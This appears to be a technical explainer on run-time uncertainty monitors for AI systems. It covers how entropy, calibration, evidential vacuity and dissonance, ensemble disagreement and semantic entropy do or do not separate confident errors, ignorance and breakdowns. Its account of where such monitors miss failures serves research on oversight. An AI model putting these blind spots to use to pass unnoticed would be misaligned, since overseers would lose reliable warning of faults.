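# Distinguishing confident error from model breakdown in uncertainty-based monitoring

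## What separates a confident error from a breakdown, and why does a monitor need to know?

In uncertainty-based monitoring, a process called a monitor watches an AI system while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems to have gone wrong. The monitor usually has no access to the right answers, so it relies on signs of uncertainty, such as the system assigning a low probability to its own output or giving several answers to the same question that disagree. These signs are fairly easy to collect but harder to interpret, because AI systems can produce wrong answers in ways that have little else in common.

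Suppose we ask three systems what year the United States entered the Second World War, which was 1941. The first works properly but answers 1942 with high confidence every time. Gorbett and Jana (2026) use this error to illustrate the problem in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. The second also works properly but lacks the date, and over several attempts it answers 1939, 1942, 1940 and 1941. The third has a software fault that corrupts its output, so it answers with a row of exclamation marks, and it does the same when we ask for the boiling point of water.

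The steady 1942 is a confident error, a single wrong output that a normally working system gives with high confidence. The same system may well give the right year for the end of the war. The scattered dates come from ignorance, meaning that a working system lacks the knowledge it needs for one input. The exclamation marks come from a breakdown, a state in which a system stops working normally across many inputs, either because of a fault in its software, hardware, sensors or weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or because its inputs have changed wholesale.

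### Where the definitions blur

These are working definitions. "Breakdown" has no settled meaning in the literature, and language model researchers have mostly argued about the word "hallucination" instead. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with that word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty and four reported having done so. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the term for "confident incorrectness", but they count any answer as confident if it does not openly express doubt, which is a looser test than requiring a high probability.

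Ignorance and confident error can overlap, because "ignorance" describes what a model lacks and "confident error" describes its output. Gorbett and Jana describe ignorance as the failure that shows up as uncertainty, but this is slightly too simple, because a model that lacks the date may still answer "1942" without hedging. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates models that do not hold the right answer in their weights from models that hold it and answer wrongly anyway. Either kind can make a confident error.

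The boundary of a breakdown is also blurred. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits inside three small open language models to imitate hardware faults. Some flips changed a temporary value in a calculation, and others changed a stored weight. A temporary fault may spoil one answer and be gone before the next question, so the wrong output has a hardware cause but hardly counts as a breakdown. A corrupted weight keeps distorting the calculation for as long as it stays in memory. An operator has to decide how many inputs count as "many".

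A model can break down and still get most of its usual answers right. In these experiments, hardware faults lowered accuracy by about five percentage points at most. Engineers call the general problem silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines as a processor producing incorrect results without the hardware indicating an error.

### Why the remedies differ

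A breakdown calls for a halt, a rollback or a repair. Qwen's *GPTQ*, a guide to a compressed format for the Qwen language models, describes a case in which one compressed model, running on several graphics processors under a particular serving program, could generate only garbled text such as a string of exclamation marks. The suggested workarounds are to use a single processor, a different compressed version or different serving software, none of which involves looking at individual answers.

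The clearest example of rollback is in training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that recomputing the latest training step after a detected fault limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *BitFlipScope* (2025) proposes ways to locate damaged weights in a finished model so that an operator can restore the model.

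If an operator restarts the system and reloads its weights, it will answer 1942 again, because the undamaged weights produce that answer. Checking the answer against a reference work, a person or another model does help. Gorbett and Jana propose using a signal that takes little compute to pick out suspect answers and send them for human review or a more compute-intensive automatic check. When the system is ignorant, the remedy is for somebody to supply the missing knowledge or for the system to decline to answer.

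Confusing a confident error with a breakdown leads to the wrong response. An operator who takes a confident error for a breakdown shuts down a system that answers most questions well, and the same error returns after the restart. If the operator instead takes a breakdown for a run of unrelated mistakes, reviewers correct answers one at a time while the fault keeps producing new errors. Sánchez (2026) makes a related point in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* about AI agents that search folders of documents. A wrong answer does not by itself identify the component that failed. The agent may have missed the right document or misread it, or the grading program may have rejected a valid answer, and each failure needs a different repair.

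### What a monitor can measure

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, called output probabilities. Suppose each year is one token, and the confident system gives 1942 a probability of 0.90, 1941 a probability of 0.08 and 1939 a probability of 0.02. Sampling draws the answer at random according to these probabilities, so about 90 runs in 100 would produce 1942. Operators can also turn the randomness off and always take the most probable token. Repeated runs should then agree whatever the model's probabilities were, so their agreement gives no information about those probabilities.

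Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible answer and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. For the confident system H is about 0.38 nats. If the ignorant system spreads its probability evenly over four years, H is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the broken system puts all its probability on the exclamation mark, H is 0. An alarm set at 1 nat would therefore catch the ignorant system and pass both the confident error and the breakdown, and of the three systems the broken one would look the most certain.

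A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, then try to resolve them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

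Calibration varies a lot with the task. When Sánchez gave GPT-5.6-sol 123 attempts at questions about a set of financial documents, with only the relevant documents in the folder, it put every answer in the 90–100 confidence band and got 82.9% right. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the same model's mean confidence at spotting such portraits was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Models from a month earlier had been overconfident by as much as 29 points on that task. More accurate models are also not always better calibrated, and the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

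Even a perfectly calibrated system makes confident errors. It is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and its confidence cannot identify which one. Wrong answers often come with high confidence. Sánchez also tested six companies' models with irrelevant documents mixed into the folder, and under the original grading, 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The share fell to about 50% in a provisional regrading that accepted some answers the first grader had rejected.

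Badly calibrated scores may still be useful to a monitor if they tend to rate wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The conjecture forecasts were poorly calibrated but had an AUROC of 0.714, which means a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gorbett and Jana found that the entropy of a model's own output had a mean AUROC of only 0.59.

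All of these AUROC figures measure how well a score separates failures from successes. They do not show how well it separates a broken system from a working one, which would require outputs from both, labelled by the state of the system. A high AUROC for wrong answers is sometimes all that a monitor's designer needs, but it does not justify concluding that a high score means the system is broken.

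Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold, and choosing one means trading off false alarms against misses, where something is wrong but no alarm sounds. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on small language models from 2024. They took questions that a model could answer reliably, changed the framing (in one version a child asks for help with a school project), and collected the wrong answers. They then set the certainty threshold to minimize the total number of confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still on the confident side, so an alarm using that threshold would miss them. A stricter threshold would catch some of these but also flag more right answers.

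The alarm's silence at 1942 is a miss if the alarm is meant to catch wrong answers, but correct if it is meant to catch breakdowns.

Distribution shift is a change that makes the inputs unlike those developers used to train or test the system. For example, a driving system trained in summer encounters it in the first snow. A wholesale change in the inputs can be a breakdown even though no part has failed, but a single odd input is not. Uncertainty may respond only weakly to such a shift. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, and uses disagreement among several of them as the warning sign. By the tenth step of a prediction, unfamiliar actions had raised the physical error by a factor of 2.6 but the disagreement by a factor of only 1.2. By the fiftieth step, disagreement was lower than it was for familiar actions.

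### States against signals

*HACK* (2025) sorts language models' errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is. The table below uses disagreement in place of certainty and adds correct outputs and breakdowns. Disagreement here means any measure of how much outputs for the same input differ, whether they come from one model or several.

| State | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
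|---|---|---|
| Correct output | The system answers 1941 every time. | The system usually answers 1941, but other years turn up in repeated runs. |
| Confident error | The system answers 1942 every time. | The system is confident of 1942 and a second model is confident of 1941. |
| Ignorance | The system lacks the date and keeps repeating one guess. | The system gives a different year on each run. |
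| Breakdown | The system answers every question with exclamation marks. | The system produces garbled text that changes from run to run. |

All four states can appear in either column. In their 2025 experiments, Simhi and colleagues found many right answers with low certainty, so a hesitant system may be right. Breakdowns occur in both columns too. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 929 bugs in the software that runs language models. Most caused crashes, which can be detected without a subtle monitor, but over 35% had other symptoms. Of the 102 bugs that produced abnormal text, 37 gave garbled characters, 20 gave meaningless output, 17 gave output that varied between software configurations even with randomness switched off, and 13 repeated the same string excessively. Operators of deployed chatbots have met similar failures.

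The level of disagreement among samples is thus weak evidence of whether a model has broken down. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such signals into models as a form of self-regulation, but it treats divergence among samples as a hypothesised sign of instability, not a validated diagnostic. Formally, there is also no threshold on a signal that can separate two states in which the signal has the same distribution.

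A monitor that compares repeated answers to one question has trouble detecting a breakdown in which the outputs all agree, such as when the model produces only exclamation marks. Comparing answers to different questions would reveal the problem. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, made that comparison and found that one corrupted bit in a model's weights can make it give the same output to more than half of a varied set of questions. In some of these cases accuracy hardly fell, so a spot check of individual answers could easily have missed the damage.

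## What do disagreement and dissonance measure in a classifier?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "sky", "truck" or "bird" for a photograph. Because the possible answers are few and known in advance, researchers can define uncertainty more exactly for classifiers than for free text, and they have tried to split it by cause. A classifier may give even odds to several classes because its training data contained nothing like the input, or because the input resembles several classes. Entropy is high in both cases. One way to separate them is to use an evidential network, which counts evidence within a single network. Another is to use an ensemble and compare several networks trained for the same task.

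### Counting evidence

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. Equal probabilities for three classes might reflect a lot of balanced evidence or none at all. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed evidential networks in 2018 to distinguish these cases. For each of the K classes, the final layer of such a network produces a non-negative number eₖ that represents the amount of evidence for class k.

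Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, interpreted these numbers through subjective logic, a formal system for opinions that may rest on incomplete evidence. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, used the same definitions:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

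bₖ = eₖ / S

vacuity = K / S

Here αₖ is the strength of class k, S is the total strength and bₖ is the belief in class k. The added 1 gives each class the same small weight before any evidence comes in. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1, and the network's probability for class k is αₖ/S. Vacuity measures the overall lack of evidence, so it falls as evidence accumulates for any class.

Dissonance is the degree to which strong evidence supports conflicting answers:

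dissonance = Σₖ bₖ × [ Σⱼ≠ₖ bⱼ Bal(bⱼ, bₖ) ] / [ Σⱼ≠ₖ bⱼ ]

Bal(bⱼ, bₖ) = 1 − |bⱼ − bₖ| / (bⱼ + bₖ)

The index j runs over every class except k. Bal, the balance of two beliefs, is 1 when they are equal and 0 when either is zero. The fraction is the average balance between class k and the other classes, weighted by their beliefs. If the other classes all have zero belief, the fraction is set to zero.

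The table works through three cases from Hu and colleagues and, in the last row, one from Zhao and colleagues.

| Strengths (α₁, α₂, α₃) | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.33 each | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 each | 1.10 | 1 | 0 |
| (20, 20, 50) | 0.22, 0.22, 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

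With strengths of (50, 1, 1), the evidence is (49, 0, 0) and S is 52, so the vacuity is 3/52, or 0.06. Only one class has nonzero belief, so the dissonance is 0. With (50, 50, 50), each belief is 49/150, or 0.327, and every balance is 1. The dissonance is three times 0.327, or 0.98, and the vacuity is 3/150, or 0.02. With (1, 1, 1), there is no evidence, so the vacuity is 1 and the dissonance is 0. Entropy is the same for (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1), but vacuity and dissonance differ.

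Vacuity and dissonance cannot both be high. The fraction in the dissonance formula never exceeds 1, so dissonance is at most the sum of the beliefs, which is 1 minus the vacuity. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, 2022) states this as a theorem. An input that is both ambiguous and unlike the training data can therefore score 0.5 on each measure but not 0.9 on each.

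The strengths (50, 1, 1) are typical of a confident answer, whether it is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails to distinguish the white side of a truck from a bright sky. If the car's classifier produces 49 units of evidence for "sky" and none for anything else, the vacuity is 0.06 and the dissonance is 0 for both an empty sky and the truck. A fault that froze the output at (50, 1, 1) would produce the same values for every later image.

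Ideally, vacuity would be high for the truck, because the training data contained no truck like it. Whether it is depends on how the network has learned to handle unfamiliar inputs.

### Tests on unfamiliar and misclassified inputs

Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary evidential training does not guarantee high vacuity far from the training data. They added two terms to the training objective. One rewards the network for high vacuity on a chosen set of outliers, and the other for high dissonance on examples whose nearest neighbours have conflicting labels. They then trained a network on three clusters of points in a plane, with outliers in the two lower corners. Vacuity became high across the whole lower part of the plane, but not at the top or along the sides, where it should also have been high. The network had learned where the outliers were placed but had not learned to recognise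 unfamiliar inputs in general.

Hu and colleagues replaced the hand-picked outliers with examples generated by a second network. These examples start far from the training data and gradually move closer, while the classifier learns to give them high vacuity. Before this extra training, the classifier gave arbitrary inputs a vacuity of only 0.2.

The table shows some of their results, as AUROCs for ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

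| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Vacuity, after outlier training | Entropy of the same network | Entropy of a plain evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.750 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.529 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.901 |

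Vacuity did very well, mostly because the network had been trained on outliers. After that training, the network's entropy separated the images almost as well as its vacuity did. Without it, the evidential network's entropy did worse than a much simpler measure, the highest probability from an ordinary softmax classifier, in ten of the eleven dataset pairings that Hu and colleagues tried.

Vacuity is of little use for finding mistakes on familiar inputs. In another test, Hu and colleagues trained a network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as unfamiliar inputs. Vacuity was high for the unfamiliar classes but extremely low for images from the training classes, including those the network misclassified. Dissonance was higher for the misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, as expected if many mistakes happen where two classes look alike.

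They also attacked the classifier by shifting each image's pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error. As they strengthened the attack, accuracy fell to chance and entropy rose to its maximum. This comes closer to a breakdown caused by a wholesale change in the inputs. However, the attack was simple and was not designed to keep the uncertainty low.

Tests on graph data gave similar results. A graph here is a set of linked items, such as research papers that cite one another, and the task is to classify each item. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) used six such datasets to compare vacuity and dissonance with three older measures: entropy; aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data; and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and so corresponds roughly to ignorance. Dissonance was best at detecting misclassified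 items, followed by entropy and aleatoric uncertainty at about the same level, then by vacuity and epistemic uncertainty. Vacuity was best at detecting items from classes that the researchers had left out of training.

Zhao, whose dissertation develops the same work, explains that the method estimates an item's evidence partly from the labelled items around it in the graph. The score therefore reflects distance from the training data, which should improve vacuity's results on this kind of test.

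Dissonance can be higher on average for misclassified inputs and still miss some errors. It can rank an error above a correct answer only if the network has some evidence for another class. If the network produces (50, 1, 1) for both the truck and the sky, the two inputs get the same dissonance. These experiments also used only working networks, so they did not test whether vacuity or dissonance would reveal a damaged one. A damaged network's evidence would come from the same damaged calculation as its answer.

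### Does the evidence mean anything?

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the network's "evidence" outputs, despite their name, generally do not reflect how much it has learned about an input.

To make the question testable, Jürgens and colleagues compared the evidence with a reference distribution. If researchers could collect the training data afresh 100 times and train an ordinary network on each collection, the 100 predictions would be close together at some inputs and would vary at others because the data left the answer uncertain. The reference distribution is this spread of predictions. An evidential network represents its uncertainty as a distribution over possible class probabilities, which narrows as S grows. If the network represents its missing knowledge faithfully, that distribution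 should be close to the reference.

The first of the two training methods considered scores only the network's average probabilities, αₖ/S. The strengths (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third, so they receive the same score. Training therefore favours neither, and could end with a vacuity of 0.02 for the first or 1 for the second. For classifiers, this follows from the form of the score, regardless of the data.

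The second way, which includes the original evidential network, imagines drawing class probabilities from the network's distribution and averages the score over the draws. With squared error, the average splits into two parts:

expected error = (error of the average probabilities) + (variance of the draws)

The variance only adds to the error, so the network can always reduce its error by becoming more certain. Jürgens and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the error measure is convex (the error of two averaged predictions is never larger than the average of their errors) and that the network is flexible enough to approximate any function. One of the best solutions then has no uncertainty left, however small the training set. In terms of evidence, S grows without limit and vacuity goes to zero.

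Designers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for certainty. The penalty's strength fixes how much total uncertainty the network can express on the training examples. The designer chooses that strength, and nothing ensures that the total matches the uncertainty the data leave. The theorem for this case is fairly weak. It covers penalties that pull the network's distribution towards a fixed one, and guarantees only that, for any source of data, the result differs from the reference for some penalty strength and some input. It does not rule out that a well-chosen strength could come close.

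The simulations count against that hope. Jürgens and colleagues used a simple problem with one input variable and two classes, so they could resample the data 100 times and compute the reference directly. Without a penalty, the averaged-score networks were almost completely certain. A penalty widened their uncertainty, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. The distance from the reference remained fairly large at all six penalty settings, from 0 to 0.5. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples and scored only their average probabilities, the strengths the networks learned varied greatly between runs.

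Jürgens and colleagues themselves offer a partial reply. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they score higher than familiar ones, so a vacuity of 0.4 need not mean anything on its own. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is probably why evidential networks do well on such tasks. The theorem about penalties also does not cover the kind of outlier training that Hu and colleagues use, because that training acts on inputs beyond the training set. But the experiment with outliers in two corners suggests that this kind of training does not produce a faithful measure either.

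In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) reports the general conclusion that evidential learning is unsuitable for properly measuring epistemic uncertainty. For monitoring, this seems right about vacuity's absolute values but too strict about its ranking of inputs. An operator can use vacuity to pick out the day's most unusual inputs if tests on similar inputs support that use. A fixed rule such as "stop when vacuity exceeds 0.5" has no general justification, because another training run could give the same input a different value.

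### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble avoids the problem of interpreting evidence by comparing the answers of several trained networks, called members. The members usually have the same design and training data but start from different random weights, so they are more alike than, for instance, two language models from different companies.

Suppose an ensemble has M members and member m gives the probabilities pₘ. The average of these is p̄. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members:

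disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

This is also the mutual information between the predicted answer and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which member made the prediction.

If two members give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for two classes, their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the disagreement is about 0.37 nats. If both members give (0.5, 0.5), the average and each member have the same entropy of 0.69 nats, so the disagreement is 0. It is also 0 if both give (0.99, 0.01), even if the answer they favour is wrong, so this measure cannot detect a confident error that all the members share.

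Dissonance can therefore be high even when disagreement is zero. Suppose ten evidential networks classify a blurred photograph, and each produces strengths of (50, 50) for two classes. Each network has a dissonance of 0.98, but the ensemble's disagreement is 0 because all ten outputs show the same conflict between the classes. In the usual terminology, this conflict counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

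An ensemble might reveal some breakdowns that a single network would not. Suppose four of five members give (0.99, 0.01) and the fifth, because of a corrupted weight, gives (0.01, 0.99). The disagreement is 0.45 nats, not far from the 0.37 nats produced by the two healthy members above, so its size would not identify the fault. A better clue would be that the same member disagreed with the others on many inputs. If the fault is in the camera, all five members receive the same bad image and may well agree about it.

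Even ideal disagreement has a limited connection with error. Hoarau proposes epistemic calibration as the condition for trusting an ensemble's spread in two-class problems. Among all inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the members, the average prediction must match how often the outcome occurs. Equivalently, the variance among the members must equal their average squared distance from the true frequency.

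In an ensemble that meets this condition, the spread therefore doesn't help predict the outcome once the average is known. For example, two groups of inputs might both have an average prediction of 0.9. In one group all the members give 0.9, and in the other some give 0.99 and some give 0.81. The outcome occurs 90% of the time in both. Disagreement could help explain why the ensemble is uncertain, and perhaps what to do about it, but it would not identify more of the wrong answers than the average does.

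Real ensembles depart from this ideal, so disagreement may still help. In Hoarau's tests on CIFAR-10 images, random forests (ensembles of decision trees) were furthest from the ideal, while two methods that create members by randomly switching off parts of one network came fairly close. In a simpler test on artificial data, an ensemble of neural networks disagreed most in a plausible region, but the members' errors were largest in slightly different places.

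### Why members agree outside their training data

Disagreement signals ignorance only if the members give different answers where their training data give no guidance. The usual training procedure does not require this. The members have the same design and learn from the same examples, so they may extend what they learned in the same way. In the world models mentioned earlier, errors on unfamiliar actions similarly grew much faster than disagreement.

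Averaging is one possible cause. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) divides a large ensemble into groups and measures the disagreement between the groups' averages. As the groups get larger, their averages all approach the average over every network the training procedure could produce, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. The argument assumes only that the members are independent products of the same procedure. The members within each group can differ as much as before, but averaging hides these differences.

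Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Their disagreement about photographs of house numbers was highest when they were treated as 24 separate members, fell when they were averaged into 12 pairs, and kept falling as the groups grew to 12 networks each. The AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar photographs also got somewhat worse.

A single wide network, with many units in each layer, may behave like an ensemble. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied their width. Accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell as the networks got wider, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Kirsch then extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by selecting different subsets of its weights. These sub-networks recovered much of the missing disagreement, which fits the idea that the wide network contained a hidden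 ensemble.

This does not prove that hidden averaging is the cause, as Kirsch acknowledges. Although disagreement shrank with width, its AUROC for telling clothing from digits improved slightly, because the scores fell for both kinds of image but kept their ranking. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 by Fellaji and Pennerath did find significantly worse detection. A fixed alarm threshold is more fragile, because one that worked for narrow networks could fail to trigger on wide ones, whose scores are all lower.

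Collapse can also come from the design of the network. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process graphs by passing information between neighbouring items, and found that ensemble members barely disagreed across eight datasets. One measure of an ensemble's value is how much more probability it gives to the correct answers than a single network does. This gain is about 20% in standard image tests, but for graph networks it was below 1% on classification tasks and typically about 5% when the task was to predict a number.

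The clearest failure was in estimating traffic speeds at unmeasured places on a road network. Vieira and colleagues compared several methods using the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a method gives more probability to what happened and which penalises confident errors heavily.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
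| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble estimated speeds better than the method that ignored location, but its negative log-likelihood was much worse because it was far too confident. Its uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes peaked at places where it had measurements. The Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby places have similar speeds, became less certain further from the measurements, as it should. The problem suits that assumption unusually well, which gave the Gaussian process an advantage. But the Bayesian network, which represents a range of possible weights, also did better than the ensemble, so graph networks can produce more useful uncertainty estimates than the ensemble's.

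When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several ensemble members into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member. This suggests that the members were making nearly the same predictions with different weights. The members also continued to agree when the researchers changed the inputs in two of the datasets so that they no longer resembled the training data. Errors grew, but the ensemble's gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

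They trace this agreement to smoothing. Passing information between neighbours tends to make their predictions similar. Suppose that all the members fit the measured places exactly. They then agree at those places, and if their predictions change only slowly from one neighbour to the next, they have little room to diverge in between. In this simple case the bound is:

V ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

V is the variance among the members, summed over all places. ρ is a limit on the average roughness of their predictions, where roughness measures how much predictions change between neighbours. E is the lowest roughness possible for predictions that fit the measurements, so ρ − E is how much additional roughness the limit allows. λ measures how well the unmeasured places are connected to the measured ones, and is small if some are poorly connected.

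The proof assumes that the average roughness of the members' predictions is at most ρ, that they fit the measurements, and that every separate part of the graph contains a measured place. A more general version allows some error in the fit. The bound is informative only if ρ is small. Vieira and colleagues give reasons to expect a small ρ in graph networks but do not prove it for trained ones. The bound covers only predictions about individual items, but in the experiments collapse also occurred in predictions about whole graphs.

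### When training determines the disagreement

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues more generally that disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead of the missing knowledge. The argument uses a small artificial problem with two kinds of input, A and B. A hidden flip of a fair coin determines the usual label at B, and each label there matches the coin 90% of the time. Labels at A are random and unrelated to the coin. All the data come from A, and the task is to predict a label at B.

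No amount of data from A reveals whether the coin is heads or tails, so the missing knowledge, measured as the mutual information between the coin and the label, is always 0.368 nats. An ensemble could represent this perfectly if half its members gave the prediction for heads, (0.9, 0.1), and half gave the prediction for tails, (0.1, 0.9). These are the two predictions from the earlier example, and their disagreement is also 0.368 nats.

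Ordinary training does not produce such an ensemble. In Young's setting, each network trains on many versions of the problem, with a new coin toss each time, and is scored on its prediction at B. Since the data from A do not help, the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5). Every well-trained member learns to give this prediction, so the disagreement disappears.

The theorem behind this, which Young calls collapse, has three assumptions:

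- The networks are able to represent the best possible prediction given the data, and no other prediction achieves as good an expected score.
- With enough training, each network approaches that prediction, whatever its random start.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions and is zero when they are identical.

Expected disagreement then goes to zero for an ensemble of any size, while the missing knowledge stays the same. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.368 nats.

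This is a serious problem for disagreement as a measure of ignorance, but the ensemble in the example is not making a confident error. Each member gives even odds, so the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 nats and would trigger an entropy-based alarm. Because the members agree, however, the disagreement measure counts all the uncertainty as chance, even though someone who knew the coin could predict the label 90% of the time. Calibration tests would not detect this mistake, because predictions of 50% come true half the time.

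The second theorem covers the opposite situation, in which many different solutions fit the training data perfectly. Young assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, labels without noise, and training by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the squared error. The starting weights are random, with a standard deviation that we can call s. For a new input x, the result is:

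variance among members = s² × r²

Here r is the length of the part of x that points in directions the training inputs do not cover. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so the members' random starting weights still affect their predictions. If the true weights came from a similar random distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ² × r². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (s/τ)², which can take any positive value because the developer chooses s. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and found a median difference of 1.9%.

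Young concludes that disagreement is initialization noise in this case. That is true of its size, but disagreement still ranks inputs in the correct order, because the ensemble's variance and the correct variance both increase with r. Under these assumptions, the two variances would give exactly the same AUROC. The problem is with any threshold that treats the ensemble's variance as an amount of missing knowledge, much as it was for vacuity.

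Real ensembles lie between these two cases, since developers stop training after a finite time and tune the starting weights. The theorems show that the amount of useful disagreement can change when only the training settings change, so a developer who retrains an ensemble would need to check its alarm threshold again. They do not predict how much useful disagreement will remain in a particular system.

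They also affect how an operator should respond to ignorance. In the coin problem, the usual advice to collect more data when epistemic uncertainty is high would help quickly if the examples came from B, but even a million more from A would be useless. Young proves that after k observations at B, the missing knowledge is at most 0.6ᵏ nats on average, or about 0.006 nats after ten observations.

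## What does asking one language model the same question many times reveal?

An ensemble needs several trained networks, and training even one large language model takes a lot of compute. Asking one model the same question several times and comparing its answers takes less. The answers all come from the same weights, so they show how the model divides its probability among possible answers, but not whether another model would have answered differently. Free-text answers are also harder to compare than a classifier's labels, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing.

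### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave it its standard form, after three of the same researchers had proposed an earlier version in 2023. The calculation has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times with randomness switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
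2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Find each group's share of the answers and take the entropy of the shares.

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the United States entered the Second World War, and it answers 1939 five times, 1941 three times and 1942 twice. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats. Ten different years would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers would give 0, even if all ten were wrong.

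This version needs only the text of the answers. If the operator can also see the model's output probabilities, p_c can instead be the total probability of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the groups' probabilities sum to 1. The two versions perform about equally well.

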